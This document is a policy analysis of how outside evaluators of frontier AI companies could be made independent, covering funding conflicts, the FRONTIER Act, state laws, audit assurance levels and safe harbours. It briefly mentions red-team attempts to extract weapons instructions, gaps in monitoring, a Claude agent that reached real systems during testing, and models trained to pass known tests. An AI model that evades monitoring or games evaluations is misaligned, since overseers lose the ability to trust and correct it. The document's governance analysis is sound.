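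OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence and say publicly whether it justified the dismissals. The reviewer wouldn't have to publish any private details. Without such a review, even an evaluator with no money from the company or friends there can learn less than it should, because the company has power over the people the evaluator needs to interview.

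### Shared expertise and shared assumptions

Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have met during their careers. If he is right, some personal ties between evaluators and companies are almost unavoidable. The two groups may also have learned to think about AI in the same way, and so miss the same problems.

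METR, for example, says it prototyped a way for developers to increase their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many companies adopted policies based on the idea. METR now reviews claims that companies make under those policies. It is very well qualified to notice when a company has misjudged a threshold, but it may be slower than an evaluator with no role in the approach to conclude that thresholds are the wrong way to manage the risk.

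Shared assumptions could also make evaluators too alarmed. METR thinks humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and many company employees have similar fears. After the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. If both groups overestimate this danger, having one review the other won't correct the mistake. A review may also do little about harms that neither group spends much time on, such as discrimination.

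Evaluators can have some of the expertise needed to assess a company without sharing all of its assumptions, because different parts of an assessment need different kinds of knowledge. For example, a specialist in opinion polls who had never used Claude could have made most of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. But someone who didn't know how companies train these models probably wouldn't have thought to ask, as METR did, about training pressure on the chain of thought. A team with both kinds of expertise would be less likely to share every assumption with the company. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society can all act as evaluators.

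Adding more organisations helps less if they share funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. METR also lists Schmidt Sciences as a funder and has received money on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation. Nothing suggests that either funder interferes with results. Still, funders choose which people and questions to support, so agreement between two groups that share funders is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that don't.

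### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Evaluators and companies have adopted or promised several protections for independence, but the AI industry doesn't use the one with the strongest evidence.

| Safeguard | Use in AI evaluation | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, repeat measurements and accuracy pay together | No known use | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance in Gujarat |
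| Limit on years with one client | No general rule | Gujarat had one, and false reports were common |
| Refusing company payment | METR, and Transluce in its OpenAI pilot | No direct test in AI |
| Publishing conflicts and working conditions | METR and SecureBio, with Transluce to follow | Exposed social ties and a rushed test, but the effect on bias is unknown |
| Appeal to a board committee | Transluce at OpenAI | None yet, as the pilot starts in December |
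| Cooling-off period | Not in Transluce's announced terms | No direct test in AI |
| Clear rules for staff who talk to evaluators | Partial, through Apollo's list of approved staff | None yet |

An untested written policy can still be useful. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions under AEF-1, so readers will be able to compare its report with the standard and complain if something is missing. But evaluators wrote and adopted that standard themselves, and Transluce's head of governance chairs the forum that publishes it. The forum can ask a company for 20 days of testing, but the company can refuse, as SecureBio's experience with Astra shows.

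Repeating Gujarat's experiment in AI would be difficult. Duflo and colleagues divided 473 plants into two groups. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so chance differences between them could easily hide the effect of a new evaluation system. Researchers could get more cases by assigning evaluators at random to individual tests. They could then compare how the same evaluator reported when the company had chosen it and when it hadn't.

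Repeat measurements would be the easiest part to copy, because they don't require changing who pays. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that this helped even under Gujarat's old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors appeared to report more accurately at their other plants when someone had recently rechecked one of their clients. In AI, the second team would need the same model and tools as the first, so the company would have to agree to give it access.

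## Laws and institutions for establishing outside evaluators

A law could give outside evaluators a right to test a company's model without its consent. Access is one of seven things a dependable system has to settle. The others are who appoints the evaluator, who pays, who may publish the findings, who certifies that evaluators are competent, what legal protection they have, and what happens after a bad finding. A gap in one can make the others useless. For example, an evaluator with full access and a secure income achieves little if nobody has to act on the report.

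### What the current rules require

The first state laws to take effect require companies to describe their use of outside evaluators, but not to use any. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company that used none could probably say so and still comply. The law protects employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers.

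*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., June 2025) noted that New York and Illinois were both considering bills that included annual third-party audits. The final version of New York's RAISE Act left out the audits, but Illinois adopted the idea in SB 315.

| Instrument | Status in late November 2026 | Rule on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published in 2025, voluntary | Outsiders test for the most serious risks, with exceptions |
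| California SB 53 | In force | Companies disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual audit of whether a company follows its own policy |
| California SB 813 | Proposed in 2025 | State-approved private bodies certify developers |
| California AB 1405 | Proposed in 2025 | AI auditors register with the state, and the public can report misconduct |
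| FRONTIER Act (US) | In a House committee, under revision | Annual audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator checks each company's controls |

The two Californian proposals concern the evaluators. As introduced, SB 813 would have given a certified company a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. That would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 more modestly proposes a public register of auditors with a complaints system, which would make bad auditors easier to identify but wouldn't show that an auditor was good.

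The EU Code goes further than the American state laws because companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for an evaluator and couldn't find one. Many companies could qualify for the second exception as long as evaluators are scarce.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. Each company promises four layers of checks, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026): technical controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently, and a board committee that receives all the reports. Business Standard's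 *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Still, a company that signed the Accord and then ignored it might face a claim similar to California's current lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about safety.

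### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It deals with more of the seven questions than any American law already passed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their duties increase with their size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check that it follows the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also retain an "independent verification organisation", or verifier, to assess continually whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

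Some laws only check whether a company obeys its own policy, but a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could also assess whether the policy is adequate. If the act had been in force when Anthropic dropped its AI R&D-4 threshold, the company would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, and its verifier could have reported that the remaining thresholds were inadequate.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard will be hard to apply because a verifier would have to weigh benefits such as medical research and economic growth against a small chance of many deaths. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo specialise in the risks, so they would probably depend on the company for much of the evidence about benefits. A company could also meet the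 standard by making its model more useful without making it safer.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers, but only after finding that every part of an applicant's plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses meet the standard. METR says that its work offers no assurance of safety, so an honest applicant might struggle to promise this much. The Under Secretary would have to either interpret "ensure" loosely or license very few verifiers.

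A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This would give verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. It might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

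The company would still choose its verifier. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but many still filed false reports. The threat of losing a licence deters false reports only if someone is likely to discover them. The bill requires the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are, but that does not replace repeating some of their tests.

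A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and violations carry fines of up to $10 million each per day. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the government must justify the order if the company asks for a hearing. These rules are much clearer than the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Claude Fable 5.

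But few bad findings will involve an imminent catastrophe. The gaps that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, probably wouldn't have qualified. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes licensed evaluators, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early.

The table compares the July version of the bill with the two voluntary agreements.

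| Question | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The company | The company, which must choose a licensed verifier if it is very large | The company |
| Who pays? | Not specified | The company may pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other | Not specified |
| What access does the evaluator get? | Enough to test the model properly | Verifiers see unredacted records at any time | Not specified |
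| Who publishes? | The company, in summary where necessary | The company publishes a redacted audit report | Reports go to a board committee |
| Who certifies competence? | The company, using the Code's criteria | The Under Secretary licenses verifiers | Nobody |
| What legal protection is there? | A promise not to retaliate against some testers | Immunity from some claims, in a June draft | None |
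| What follows a bad finding? | The company must address it in its report to the EU's AI Office | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The board committee makes sure the company fixes it |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explained in June that the immunity comes from an earlier draft, in which verifiers could not be sued for losses caused by a model they had audited. One lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit, so few would apply for a licence without some protection. But if the protection were complete, a careless verifier would risk only its licence. A cap on damages, or immunity that doesn't cover gross negligence, would be a reasonable compromise.

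The bill has been slow to advance. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a House vote in December. Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Her version would require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Any version that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

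The biggest change affects the states. The July bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party audits. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, but said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that state laws should remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. That condition is sensible because the first federal audits wouldn't be due until a year after the bill became law. Under the revision Trahan outlined on 19 November, state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hasn't released the full text, and it isn't clear who would decide which law is more protective.

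### What each level of audit lets a reader conclude

A law can require an audit without making clear how much the audit proves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so that readers can tell a three-week test from a thorough investigation.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
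| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system | The tested system has no glaring problems | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | The company ran the tests it described and followed its rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
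| 3 (high) | Years, with access to every model and all relevant staff | The company is very unlikely to be hiding a major training run or a serious safety gap | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous, with hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company's claims hold even if it is trying hard to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

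Brundage and colleagues describe the cost figures as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, though level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies followed this advice.

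The levels matter because an audit can be accurate about everything it covered and still mislead. The auditors may test a company's main product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved an unreleased model. The company may also change a filter or add a tool after the audit, and components that are safe alone may be dangerous in combination. A well-protected public product can also distract from poor security around the model's weights, which a thief could use without the product's safeguards.

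By these criteria, Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI could probably provide only limited assurance, since it covers a handful of models and its announced terms include no staff interviews. METR's top-tier access at Anthropic is closer to level 2, but it isn't level 3 because METR can't see everything and Anthropic can still redact what it publishes. Neither arrangement is evidence that a company has no hidden projects.

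If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors already do. Readers could then count the missing evidence against the company, which they can't safely do if they don't know what the auditor asked for.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the conditions evaluators work under, while the assurance levels describe how much confidence their results deserve. Readers need both, because even a skilled team's failure to find a problem means less when the test is as rushed as SecureBio's was with GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can't enforce AEF-1, but the FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, and to base them partly on existing best practice. If those requirements included AEF-1's conditions, companies could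 no longer refuse them.

### A fund that breaks the payment link

None of the rules above stops a company from paying the evaluator it has chosen. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, move assessors to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

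One proposed model for outside evaluators is TÜV, the German inspection system. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This shows that an industry can set up credible inspections before the law requires them. But the founders were also paying to insure each other's boilers, so a lenient inspection would have cost them money. AI companies don't insure each other, and a rival's accident might help them.

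The Gujarat experiment gives some support to central payment, but only as part of a package. A central fund would help most by reducing assessors' fear of losing a client, since a company couldn't replace an assessor that wrote a harsh report.

The fund would still depend on companies' goodwill if they could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, to set it up and provide the first money. That would be quick, but it would give the industry a lot of influence over the fund's design. A compulsory levy would be safer.

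Capital spending is also a poor basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers may have little of it. The FRONTIER Act's measure is better because it counts spending on AI development, training, security and evaluation however a company's accountants classify it. With a 0.05% levy, a company at the bill's $10 billion threshold for very large developers would pay $5 million over three years, or about $1.7 million a year. That would pay for one audit at level 2, so covering several kinds of risk at the smallest of these companies would require a higher rate.

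### A safe harbour for researchers who test without permission

A fund pays evaluators who have a formal role, but people without one can also find dangerous flaws in public models. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon may be breaking the company's terms of use, even if the aim is to report the problem. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise, in a law or a company's policy, that people who test in good faith and follow certain rules will not face either response.

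Software security has had safe harbours for years, along with rewards for people who report bugs. According to Freedom to Tinker, many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted the same for AI. Nicholas Carlini, then a Google DeepMind researcher who had previously tested software for weaknesses, said that AI had no comparable routine for reporting them. For example, it isn't clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies have built into their products. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a reporting system that would include a way to settle disputes. Bommasani and colleagues later recommended safe harbours to California's governor.

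A researcher might have to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, stop testing once a flaw is clear, and give the company time to fix it before publishing. In return, the company would not close the researcher's accounts or sue. Companies that sign the EU Code already agree to a limited version of this arrangement, under which they take no legal or technical action against approved outside evaluators who test a model after its release and follow similar rules.

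A safe harbour should not shield researchers from claims by third parties they harm. If an AI agent under test breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital should still be able to sue the person who ran the test. This is a realistic worry, because a simple configuration mistake let Claude into real systems during tests run by professionals. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbours to cover only researchers who follow best practices, and to leave no gap in liability.

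Companies fairly object that a criminal looking for weapons instructions can also claim to be a researcher. A promise not to sue creates little danger, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but a promise not to close accounts is riskier because the company has to decide at once whether to believe the claim. An independent body could register researchers in advance and hear appeals against account closures.

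Uninvited testers can't access unreleased models or internal records, so their work offers limited assurance at best. But a safe harbour for them requires few resources and doesn't depend on finding full-time evaluators, which is the hardest part of every other proposal.

### How many evaluators the system would need

If six assessors need three months to answer one question about one company, such as whether its models could help somebody make a biological weapon, the work takes 1.5 person-years. Answering the same question for all six companies that signed the White House Accord would take nine person-years.

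A useful system would assess more than one risk, and the table assumes four: hacking, biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated AI research. It also assumes that assessors spend 60% of their time on assessments and the rest on training, administration and developing tests.

| Work at six companies | Person-years | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| One question, once a year | 9 | 15 |
| Four questions, once a year | 36 | 60 |
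| Four questions, three times a year | 108 | 180 |

Recent assessments suggest that 1.5 person-years may be too high. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on four claims at OpenAI, or also half a person-year per claim. At that rate, the staff needed would fall to 5, 20 and 60. But Apollo's four claims are closely related, so they should take less work than four separate subjects. Neither team had to provide a defined level of assurance, either.

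METR, the field's best-known evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so even a yearly check on four questions could take more people than it employs. Repeating a random 20% of the work, as in Gujarat, would add about seven person-years. These numbers are small for an industry worth trillions of dollars, but the people aren't interchangeable, since a specialist in viruses can't take over a hacking test. Nvidia might need less attention than the other signatories because it mainly makes chips. Microsoft might need to be added; its chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

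Money is a smaller problem. At $1 million per question per company, the low end of the estimate for level 2, asking four questions at six companies once a year would cost $24 million, and asking them three times a year would cost $72 million. METR alone has recently secured commitments for almost that much but still struggles to hire.

### Cost, delay, secrecy and box-ticking

The largest companies could easily afford audits. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for very large developers would have about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so four audits at $1 million each would cost it 0.24% of that, plus its employees' time. The cost would be a much bigger burden on a start-up, so the bill exempts companies below its thresholds from audits. This exemption is risky because a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's.

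Delay is a more serious objection. If every new model had to wait three months for an audit, companies would release far fewer models, and security teams would wait longer for better tools. But most of an audit doesn't have to happen just before a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring in between. The FRONTIER Act also relies on continuing assessment and doesn't require a verifier's approval before release. Under this approach, a dangerous model could reach the public before anyone outside the company had checked it. A short, compulsory check of the final safeguards before release would cover the most urgent part of the audit, and might have prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 before the UK institute could verify OpenAI's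 fix.

Companies worry that giving more evaluators more access will leak more secrets. Businesses already handle this problem during mergers, when a small team from one company examines another's confidential records in a secure room and stays out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. New software may also help. OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact their published reports if they justified the redactions, while verifiers saw everything. This would protect most secrets, although the public would still have to trust the verifier's account.

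Audits can also turn into box-ticking, in which auditors follow the procedure but fail to find problems. A fixed checklist is especially risky in AI because the technology changes quickly and companies can train their models to pass known tests. Fathom proposes a competitive market in which licensed verifiers choose their own methods and the government revokes the licences of those whose work proves inadequate. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that a trusted audit would help insurers price cover for AI risks. Freedman runs Fathom, so he is defending his own organisation's proposal.

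Competition among verifiers improves audits only if customers want thorough ones. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster wants a thorough audit, but an AI company in a hurry to release a model may prefer a quick and lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. The United States responded to such scandals by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. If that body chose the verifiers and repeated some of their tests, verifiers would have to compete on accuracy. But it would need its own experts, and would have to hire them from the same small group of people as the verifiers.
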